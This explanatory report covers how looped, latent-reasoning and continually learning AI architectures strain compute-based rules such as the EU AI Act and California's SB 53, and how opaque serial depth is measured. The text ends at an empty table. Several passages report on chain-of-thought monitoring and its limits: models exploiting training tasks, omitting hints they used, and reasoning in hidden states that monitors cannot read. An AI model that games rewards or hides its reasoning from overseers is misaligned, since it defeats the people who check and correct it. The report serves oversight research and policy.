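# Governing AI systems with radically different architectures

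## What makes an AI architecture radically different?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company practices that people use to direct AI systems and limit the harm they do. Most of it developed when AI systems were typically large neural networks that a developer trained once at great expense, released in a fixed form, and could watch reasoning in more or less readable text. A system's architecture is how its computation is organised: its parts, how information passes between them, and what hardware it runs on. Engineers change architectures constantly, and most changes matter only for computing costs. A change matters to governance when it removes something overseers relied on, such as text they could read or a fixed system they could test.

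### How a language model produces text

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights. The developer sets them by training the network on an enormous quantity of text. The network predicts each next piece of text, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the correct piece slightly more probable. Later training uses people's ratings of the model's answers and, for models meant to reason, problems whose answers a program can check. The usual measure of training is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

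The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017, and a transformer writes like this:

1. It splits the text so far into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers.
2. The lists pass up through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's list takes in information from the tokens before it, and the layer's weights then transform the result.
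3. At the top of the stack, the model converts the last list into a probability for every token it knows.
4. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again from the first step.

Information in this process only travels upward through the layers. A result from layer 60 can reach layer 61, at the same token or a later one, but it can get back to layer 5 only through the token the model writes. So a model with 80 layers that answers immediately can do at most 80 layers of consecutive computation, however long the question is. If it writes 1,000 tokens of working first, the longest possible chain of computation grows to 80,000 layers and passes through visible text a thousand times.

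Overseers care about the chain of thought, the model's written working, because of the restriction on how information travels. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with authors from several competing laboratories, argues that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. People can usually understand this working because the model learned to write from human text. A second model can therefore read it and flag trouble before an action goes through. Such monitoring has caught real misbehaviour, including models that wrote "Let's hack" when exploiting flaws in their training tasks. Training for reasoning mostly rewards the final answer, not the working, so the working can contain an intention that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

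A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its thinking, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. A model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning at all. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) collects the later evidence. When Anthropic planted hints in test questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since shown that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it, so those figures probably make the written reasoning look less honest than it is. In a simulation, the UK AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model look for violations in another's records. It missed 19% of the offending records when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full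 chain of thought. A plausible written excuse may have misled it, but OpenAI's documentation gives neither a reason nor the number of records, so the result is weak evidence. Other experiments found problems that only the written reasoning revealed. Readable reasoning is good evidence, and overseers would be worse off without it, but it needs checking against what the system did.

When training ends, the developer stops changing the model's weights, tests the model and releases it. Conversations don't change this frozen model, so every user gets the same weights. Updates arrive as new versions, which the developer can test again. The value of testing before release depends on people using the same model that was tested.

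### Four departures from the pattern

Hidden reasoning has gone furthest towards ordinary use. It is also called latent reasoning, and it is carried in a model's internal numbers instead of being written out as text. One way to get more of it is to run some layers repeatedly before writing each token, with no readable output between passes. Engineers call this recurrent depth or a looped transformer. Inkling 2 Mini is a current example that anyone can download. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model runs its middle layers three times for every token so that it reaches answers in fewer tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explanations of language models, reports that the first six of its 24 layers run once, the middle twelve run three times and the last six run once, which makes 48 layers of computation per token.

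Larger systems also run some layers more than once. The Chinese company Z.ai announced its flagship model, GLM-5.4, in the same week of November 2026, and it runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. OpenAI used the method in part of GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reported that some safety experts feared it would bring forward the point when people can no longer follow what AI agents are reasoning about.

Raschka thinks looping is a "tiny architectural tweak". He points out that a second pass adds hidden computation before the next token, but so does making an ordinary model bigger, and neither stops the model from writing a chain of thought. This seems right for two or three passes, but the number of passes is a setting, and raising it is easier than training a deeper network. Thinking Machines Lab built a research version of Inkling 2 Mini with a variable number of passes. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), a report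 on the Russian technology site iXBT, says the model kept improving on a test of sequential logic up to ten passes, though it had trained with five at most. An overseer needs to know how much computation such a model can do between two readable points (its opaque serial depth), which can't be determined from the label "looped".

In stronger versions, the model replaces the written steps with lists of numbers that it feeds back into itself. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. As of late 2026, the mild form already runs on people's laptops, but the stronger versions are still a research problem and don't yet work very well. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, report that existing methods do worse than written reasoning in models with more than a billion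 parameters (roughly, weights), and that the gap widens as models get larger.

Continual learning, or learning after release, breaks the other half of the pattern. In a weak form that is already familiar, an assistant saves notes about a user and reads them back next time, which gives it a lasting memory without changing its weights. In a stronger form, the weights change too. Titans, an architecture that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, includes a memory module whose weights change as it reads, and change more when the text differs more from what the module predicted. It is a research design, not a consumer product. An operator of such a system could discard the changes after each session or keep them. If the changes are kept, the system gradually becomes different from the one its developer tested.

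Other architectures differ in their hardware. Ordinary chips use much of their time and energy moving numbers between memory and processor. Neuromorphic chips, modeled on nervous systems, keep memory and processing together. Many of them compute with brief events called spikes, so parts of the chip stay idle when they have no spikes to process. Intel built Hala Point for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. It links 1,152 neuromorphic chips and can simulate up to 1.15 billion neurons. It is also a research machine, and the large commercial models run on more conventional processors.

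Computers that use living neurons are the strangest and least proven case. The CL1, from the Australian company Cortical Labs, grows human neurons on a silicon chip. Electrodes send signals to the cells and read their responses, and the cells adapt to the feedback. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company and its partners switched on a rack of twenty CL1 units in Singapore in August 2026. It is unclear what the rack can do. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) notes that nobody has published benchmarks that would allow a comparison with ordinary servers, and that the cells last about six months. Reports also disagree on the number of neurons per unit, which IO+ puts at 800,000 and TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* puts at about 200,000.

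World models and text diffusion models also come up often in this debate. A world model learns to predict how an environment will change after an action, so a system can test a plan internally before acting on it. A text diffusion model starts from a masked or scrambled passage and refines many positions at once over several rounds, whereas a standard language model writes one token after another.

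### Hard to predict, hard to read, hard to stop

People who worry about unfamiliar architectures often say such systems would be "uncontrollable", a word that covers at least three problems with different remedies.

A system can be hard to predict before anyone builds it. Nanbeige makes a small looped model that runs its whole stack of layers twice. Its engineers tried more passes but gained little, according to Raschka's summary of their report. Thinking Machines Lab saw gains up to ten passes on its logic test. The models and measures differ, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but neither team could have predicted its result from the design alone. A regulator asked to approve or forbid "looping" in advance would have had even less information.

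An architecture can also differ in how hard it is to read while running. *20 ГБ и ноутбук* reports that, in the research version of Inkling 2 Mini, going from one pass to three raised the time horizon of problems the model could solve without writing any working from 16 seconds to 37. On a problem within that range, an overseer may see an answer but no reasoning. The developer also reports that with more passes, the chains of thought the model did write grew shorter but stayed readable, and the results of tests for hidden malicious behaviour got no noticeably worse. The loss of readability at this scale seems real but small, though the evidence comes from the developer's tests of its own model.

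Some systems are hard to correct or stop. Inkling 2 Mini's weights are about 20 gigabytes, and Thinking Machines Lab has shown the model running on a laptop with no internet connection. If a dangerous flaw is found, the company can publish a repaired version, but it can't correct or stop the copies people already have. The same is true of an ordinary transformer with downloadable weights, even if all its reasoning is legible, so the problem doesn't come from looping.

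In practice, a system can pose one of these problems without posing the others. A dish of neurons is hard to interpret, because a log of its electrical activity is far from an explanation, but it is very easy to stop, because the cells die without life support. Testing a design in stages, starting at small scale, helps people predict its behavior but does nothing to control a copy on a stranger's laptop.

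An unfamiliar architecture can also have advantages for oversight. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, was trained by scoring its internal state after every pass, so each state has to be good enough to produce a sensible next token. Standard training doesn't require this of a transformer's middle layers. Raschka notes that Ouro's released code computes all four passes by default and stores the state after each one. An overseer could turn those states into tokens and see where a later pass changed the answer. This would give only one token per pass, whereas a chain of thought might give a paragraph of reasons, and it wouldn't show why the answer changed. But a looped model also has a control that an ordinary transformer lacks. In Ouro's code, the operator can lower the number of passes, which directly reduces the amount of hidden computation. People worry about that number increasing, but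 a rule could cap it.

### What a governance model is

A governance model specifies who must do what, what triggers the duty, what evidence satisfies it, and who checks. In car safety, for example, a manufacturer that wants to sell a new model must show through a crash test that the car protects its occupants, and in many countries an approval authority checks the results.

For AI, a simple version might require any developer whose training compute passes some threshold to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, with an outside body reviewing the results. A change of architecture can upset each part of that, including the compute threshold that triggers it. *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), another iXBT report, says that Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by adapting a model it had already trained. In the company's comparison on a smaller model, the conversion brought a marked improvement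 for about 10% more training compute. Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models of two to three trillion. No independent results supported that claim at launch, and it may well overstate the model's ability. But if it is even partly true, a threshold based on training compute would barely reflect the gain.

The evidence is also vulnerable because reading the chain of thought becomes a weaker test as the system does more of its reasoning without writing it down. An outside check made once, before release, becomes outdated if the system keeps learning. And when users can download the weights and retrain them, it is no longer clear which "developer" owes the duty.

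Korbak and colleagues in effect offer a partial governance model for one of these cases. They ask developers to measure how monitorable their models' reasoning is, publish the results in system cards (the technical documents that accompany a release), and consider them when deciding whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought. This specifies who should act and what evidence they should produce, but leaves developers to check their own results.

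## What do existing AI rules assume about the systems they cover?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a particular architecture, but the definitions and thresholds that decide who has to comply contain assumptions about the technology. Lawmakers needed something they could measure, and for large models they mostly chose the amount of computation used in training. This was reasonable for the models that existed at the time, but it works less well for a model that gets its abilities some other way.

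The AI Act has two main sets of rules. One covers AI systems with risky uses, such as ranking job applicants or running critical infrastructure. The other covers the general-purpose models that AI systems are built on, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The general-purpose rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

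The high-risk rules haven't started yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027 for risky uses and August 2028 for safety components in products, according to law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Omnibus took effect in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act. So in December 2026 the Commission can enforce the rules about models but not the high-risk rules, and the rules about models depend more on how engineers build the technology.

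### Definitions, from broad to narrow

The AI Act defines an AI system very broadly, as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. The system may also adapt after release. The definition doesn't mention neural networks or tokens, so it covers looped models and text diffusion models as easily as ordinary transformers. SB 53's definition is almost the same, but the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers any "engineered or machine-based system", which may fit neurons grown on a chip more easily.

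The high-risk rules don't depend much on architecture either. They classify a system by the purpose its provider (the company that puts it on the market) intends, as shown in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a program's scores are the main basis for choosing between job applicants, it is high-risk whatever computation produces the scores. The one exception concerns systems already in service before the new deadlines. Mayer Brown explains that the rules cover these only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a transformer with something quite different would presumably count, but it is unclear whether adding a second pass through the same layers would.

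The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is narrower. Such a model shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of different tasks. A company couldn't tell from that alone whether its model qualified, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

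Both halves of the test contain an assumption about architecture. For the compute figure, Commission staff estimated the compute used to train eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the most parameters had used the least compute, because its developer trained it on much less text than some of the others. Size and compute were therefore only loosely related even among conventional models, and the threshold reflects how much compute companies were using to train small models in about 2025. A more efficient design could be just as general with less compute.

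The other half assumes that general ability comes with language. The Commission reasons that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech meets the test's criteria but isn't general-purpose, because it does one thing. A chess program or a weather model trained with the same compute fails the test because it produces no language. A world model that controls many kinds of robot would also fail if it produced only movements and internal predictions, even though it might be very general.

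Under the guidelines, a model that fails the test but "exceptionally" shows real generality still counts as general-purpose. So the law can cover the robot model, but someone has to make the case for it individually, whereas a chatbot of the same size qualifies automatically.

### How the EU counts compute

The Act sets a second, much higher compute threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this category if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training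 compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if they expect to cross the threshold.

The European Commission says the total should include all the computation that contributes to the model's abilities before release, such as fine-tuning after that main run. If a provider uses a model to write private training examples and keeps only the best ten out of every hundred, it must count the computation for all hundred. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose answers the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. This last exclusion is a gap, because imitating a stronger model is one of the ways to get a capable one with less computation.

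Providers can estimate the figure in two ways. They can work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached:

C = N × L × H × U

They can also work from the architecture, multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. In each pass, the network makes its predictions (forwards) and then calculates how to adjust every weight (backwards). The Commission correctly notes that "essentially all" current general-purpose models learn this way. Both methods require a machine whose work can be counted in arithmetic operations, which makes them hard to apply to chips that compute with spikes.

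For some large transformers there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass for each token. The Commission limits the shortcut to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. The shortcut also assumes that the model uses each parameter only once per token, but a looped model reuses parameters.

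### A worked example

The following model is invented, to illustrate the arithmetic. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10% below the systemic-risk line, so the Act doesn't presume systemic risk. If the developer instead designs the model so that every layer runs twice during training, the number of parameters and the amount of text stay the same, but the total compute doubles to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the line, so the developer must notify the Commission.

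So the threshold does respond to looping, as long as the looping happens in training. What fails is the shortcut. Someone who put the looped model's parameters and tokens into the formula would still get 9 × 10^24, half the real amount. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and this one would be far outside that. Estimating from the hardware would avoid the mistake, because chips that do twice the work run for about twice as long. (The 30% margin also matters for the unlooped model. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 could conceal a true figure as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the line.)

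The training compute figure doesn't include passes added in use. Suppose the developer halves the looped model to 50 billion parameters. Training with two passes now takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the model back under the threshold. After release, the operator raises the number of passes to four. Each token now gets as much computation as it would from the 100-billion-parameter model running twice, but the training figure stays the same. The two models wouldn't necessarily be equally capable, since repeating layers may help less than having new ones. But Thinking Machines Lab's research model did improve when it ran more passes than it had trained with, so the uncounted passes can add capability.

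A company can also add loops to an existing model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4. The EU rules work quite well if the company converts its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the extra training counts toward the model's total compute and the duty to assess risks continues. If conversion adds about 10% more compute, as Z.ai reports, a model that started at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold during conversion.

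The rules differ when one company downloads and converts another company's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This threshold is meant to spare the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, and it seems right for them. But a conversion that used 10% of the original compute would also fall well below it. Under the rule, a change that takes little compute counts as minor, but doubling a model's hidden computation takes little additional training and may not be minor.

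### The duty to describe the architecture

The AI Act directly addresses architecture in one place, its documentation rules for general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation covering the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, which the AI Office can request at any time. They must also give information about the architecture, without waiting for a request, to companies that build the model into their own products. Providers must keep both sets of documents up to date for as long as the model is in use.

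This duty will probably survive a change of architecture better than the thresholds, because it assumes only that there is a design to describe. The AI Office could use it to find out how many times a model runs its layers, or whether latent reasoning has replaced some of its written steps. Open-source providers can be exempt, but only if they publish the weights and architecture and the model does not have systemic risk.

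However, a provider can fully meet the documentation duty by accurately describing a model whose reasoning nobody can read. The European Commission's FAQ lists the obligations on systemic-risk models, and none requires providers to keep reasoning readable. If a new architecture makes monitoring harder, that has to come up in the provider's risk assessment or in the Office's questions about it.

### California, New York and Illinois

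Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* records that California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law covers "frontier models", meaning broadly trained and adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes. It also includes operations on whole numbers, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

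Under SB 53, every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. "Large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments at each release, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Revenue doesn't depend on architecture, which makes it useful for entity-based regulation. But a company's revenue matters only after it crosses the compute threshold, so a very rich company with a very efficient model could remain outside the law.

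Neither version of the hypothetical model would come under SB 53. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the model would need twelve passes to exceed 10^26 operations in training.

The release reports list such things as languages, types of output and intended uses, but don't have to describe the architecture. The incident rules depend on architecture in a less obvious way. Under the AGORA text, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer can only report deception that it notices. If a model did more of its reasoning in hidden states, its developer might report fewer incidents, and the state government couldn't tell whether the model was behaving better or the developer was seeing less.

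New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use compute and revenue to determine which developers they cover. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. Similar measures across states make compliance simpler for companies, but a model that falls below one state's compute threshold will probably fall below the others.

California's legislators seem to have expected their threshold to become outdated. They wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute and revenue do well on these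 criteria, but measures of a model's capabilities mostly don't, because nobody can take them before the model exists. The review may well change the threshold but still rely on compute and revenue.

### When ability comes from somewhere else

The general case against these laws predates the current argument over looped models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that nearly all regulation of advanced AI relied on one technical belief, that models improve mainly through bigger pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). While this was true, regulators could roughly forecast a training run's results from its inputs, and they only had to watch a few companies because the runs were so expensive.

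If progress comes from sources other than larger pretraining runs, more companies can reach the level that pretraining alone makes possible. Their next improvements then come from research ideas, which are harder for regulators to anticipate than chip purchases. The AI Act has several routes to systemic-risk status, and compute only creates a presumption. But Caputo argued that officials can't evaluate every model that might be general-purpose, so in practice they rely mostly on the compute threshold. For everything else, they rely on knowing which companies are leading, and that gets harder as more companies compete.

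In January 2025 Caputo gave a lot of weight to reports that pretraining was reaching diminishing returns, but allowed that a breakthrough could restore the old pattern, in which case the existing rules would keep working. Fifteen months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months, so companies were evidently still devoting compute to training. The crowding that Caputo predicted does seem to be happening, but it can happen without diminishing returns. Any fixed threshold gets crowded as computing becomes cheaper, even if the best models keep advancing.

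Caputo also doubted that the Act's reference to "cumulative" training compute could cover the new reasoning models. Six months later the Commission interpreted it more broadly, telling providers to count the compute used for fine-tuning and for privately generated training data. This answers part of the objection, but computation that happens when people use the model is still not counted.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) develop this last point in *Position*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which develops models that these rules cover, and the rest work at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They focus on "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from a better base model. Regulating models works only if the developer can find dangerous abilities before release, so it becomes less effective when other people can cheaply add abilities afterwards.

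Inference gain comes from using more computation when a model runs. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, which matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it generate and combine many attempts. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These results show that a weaker model can catch up on particular benchmarks, not that it has become as dangerous. But they mean that two models with the same training compute can perform very differently, depending on how much computation their users are willing to use.

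Extra loops are also a form of inference gain, and a worse one for an overseer, because they add no text to read.

Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate instructions, or several copies working together. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Once someone works out how to build such a system, others can copy it for very little, and the model's original developer can't test for every version.

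Asset gain comes from things the developer never had, such as classified data, laboratory equipment or a government's expertise. The evidence for it is thinner, mainly because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. If data on, say, undisclosed software vulnerabilities had anything close to that effect, a test before release could miss most of the danger. But few organisations hold such assets.

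An obvious objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Most of the impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models should control most of the risk. Goemans and colleagues accept some of this and want other rules to complement model regulation, not replace it. They argue that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach dangerous capabilities without the best model. This seems a good reason not to rely on training compute alone, but it doesn't show that the thresholds have already stopped working, because most of the evidence is about particular benchmarks and a few striking cases.

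### Thresholds as a first filter

Compute thresholds seem to work better as a first filter than as a measure of danger. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It needs an easy way to pick out the models that deserve attention from a very large number, preferably before anyone builds them. Capability tests require a finished model, but a company knows its computing budget in advance, and very few companies could use 10^25 FLOP without planning to.

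A filter like this will misclassify some models, and the Act has a procedure for each kind of mistake. A provider whose model is above the threshold but isn't among the most advanced can submit evidence of this, such as test results and details of the architecture. Promising good safeguards isn't enough, since the underlying risk would remain. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Compute is only one of the criteria. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* gives other examples, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the types of input and output. So the Commission could designate the invented 50-billion-parameter model if it performed like a much larger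 one.

Unusual architectures don't escape the law, at least in Europe, because the Commission can designate models that fall below the compute line. But designation is slower than the presumption that applies above it. A company that crosses the line may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training, whereas a company below the line takes on the extra duties only when it hears that the Commission has designated its model. By then the model may have been in use for months, and if the company has released the weights, it can't recall the copies.

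Someone also has to notice a model below the threshold, because its provider doesn't have to notify anyone and the AI Office sees its technical documentation only if it asks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office will probably spend its time on the companies it already knows, much as Caputo expected. It could make better use of its power to request documents by asking smaller providers with strong test results what is unusual about their designs.

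The political pressure is mostly about where the threshold is set. In August 2025 MLex reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year but had postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi, and the Omnibus changes that Mayer Brown lists don't include one.

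Raising the threshold would let the Office stop processing routine notifications and spend more time looking for exceptions. But it would also create more exceptions, because every efficient model between the old threshold and the new one would be covered only if it were designated. The Commission postponed its work on the criteria for designation.

Under California's SB 53, no official can extend the law to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. If the Department of Technology concludes that a new architecture has made this threshold obsolete, it can recommend a change, but only the Legislature can make one.

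| Provision | What it assumes | Architecture that breaks or strains it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: definition of an AI system | A machine works out its outputs from its inputs | Very few; living neurons strain "machine-based" |
| EU guidelines: general-purpose test (10^23 FLOP and type of output) | General ability needs a lot of training and comes with language, images or video | A world model that outputs only actions; a very efficient small model |
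| AI Act: presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP | Ability depends mainly on computation before release | A looped model that runs extra passes in use |
| EU guidelines: 6 × parameters × tokens | The model uses every parameter once per token | A model that loops during training |
| EU guidelines: one-third rule for modified models | A cheap modification is a minor one | A downloaded transformer that another company converts to a looped model |
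| AI Act: designation by the Commission | Officials will notice a capable model below the line | Any efficient design from a little-known developer |
| AI Act: documentation of architecture | A written description can stay accurate | A system that changes its own weights or structure in use |
| SB 53: 10^26 operations, then $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk comes from models with very large training runs | An efficient model below the compute line, whatever its developer earns |
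| SB 53: reporting of deceptive models | The developer can detect the deception | A model that reasons in hidden states |

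## How much can a model reason without writing it down?

An ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one stretch without writing it down. Other architectures relax the limit, and engineers can estimate by how much before anyone trains the model.

### Why long reasoning goes through text

The limit is on the number of consecutive steps. A transformer performs billions of operations for each token, but it does most of them in parallel. This works well for some problems. For example, a machine can add up 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. In other problems, each step needs the result of the one before, so doing more operations in parallel doesn't help. Planning is probably like this. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains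 that computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that no shallow computation (one with few consecutive steps) can solve planning problems in general.

When a problem needs more consecutive steps than a transformer's layers can perform, the model has to write down an interim result and read it back. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks to solve nested arithmetic with no written working. A 12-layer network got 93.6% of the answers right when the expressions had 10 operations, but only 34.8% when they had 24. A two-layer network got 7.5% of the longer ones. Running the same layers several times adds depth without adding weights. A two-layer network trained to run its layers six times got 78%, and a three-layer network that ran its layers four times got 92.2%.

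### Ways around the limit

Recurrent depth, the method in that experiment, lets a result from a late layer return to an early one without being written as text. This raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to write a token after some number of passes through the repeated layers, though that number can vary. ByteDance's looped model Ouro, which Zhu and colleagues built, has a small added component that estimates after each pass whether another would help, so the operator can let easy tokens exit early and give hard ones more hidden computation.

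*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Meta's Coconut, which can reason without producing tokens. In its "latent mode", Coconut feeds the top layer's whole list of numbers, called a "continuous thought", back in as its next input. Its developers started with examples that had written reasoning steps. At each stage of training, they replaced one more written step with one or more continuous thoughts. Training required these thoughts only to help the model predict what came next, not to contain what the deleted steps had said, so even an overseer who had the original steps wouldn't know what had replaced them.

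*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a later design that is harder to spot. The model feeds its top layer's numbers back in while it writes, without running any layers an extra time for each token. It can still produce a chain of thought, and the text may look normal, but the model also has a second route for its reasoning that people can't read. Readable text therefore doesn't establish that the reasoning had to pass through that text.

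Hidden memory can extend the chain of hidden reasoning beyond one conversation. Notes saved in plain text don't lengthen the hidden chain, because people can read them. But if an assistant saves lists of internal numbers, it can read them back a week later, work on them further and save the result. The length of the hidden chain then depends on how often people use the system rather than on the size of the model.

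### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turned this into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform between two points that people can read. Counting layers is a rough way to estimate it, but engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, and some layers do more consecutive work than others. The researchers borrowed a more exact idea from computer science, circuit depth, which counts simple operations:

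1. Describe the system as a network of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.
2. Mark the points that people can read. In an ordinary language model these are the tokens.
3. Trace every route back from each readable point, stopping when it reaches another readable point.
4. Add up the operations along each route. Combining n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the machine can combine them in pairs.
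5. Take the longest route.

Strictly, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest network of operations that would give the same outputs, since a wasteful program shouldn't make a model look deeper than it is. The definition excludes extremely large networks, because a giant table listing the answer to every possible question would have very little depth. Nobody can search all the remaining networks, so the method gives an upper bound on the depth.

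Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit's last step is to turn negative numbers into zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the function (1), which makes 2.
- The second multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the results in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), which makes 4.
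- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same method works for real models, though there is much more to count. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of four Google models that the researchers measured, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token takes in information only from nearby text, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four look at the whole text and have a depth of 181 at the greatest length the model accepts. Reading in the token and choosing the next one add 48:

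(22 × 169) + (4 × 181) + 48 = 4,490

Hand calculations like this can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a free program that does them in seconds. It misses some shortcuts and gives figures about 28% higher.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
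| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Developers have mostly made models wider as well as deeper, and width adds little to the number of consecutive steps.

### How depth grows in different architectures

The formulas for growth show why architecture matters more than size. In them, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is how many numbers represent each token. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they are better for comparing designs than for estimating any one model's depth.

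| Architecture | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
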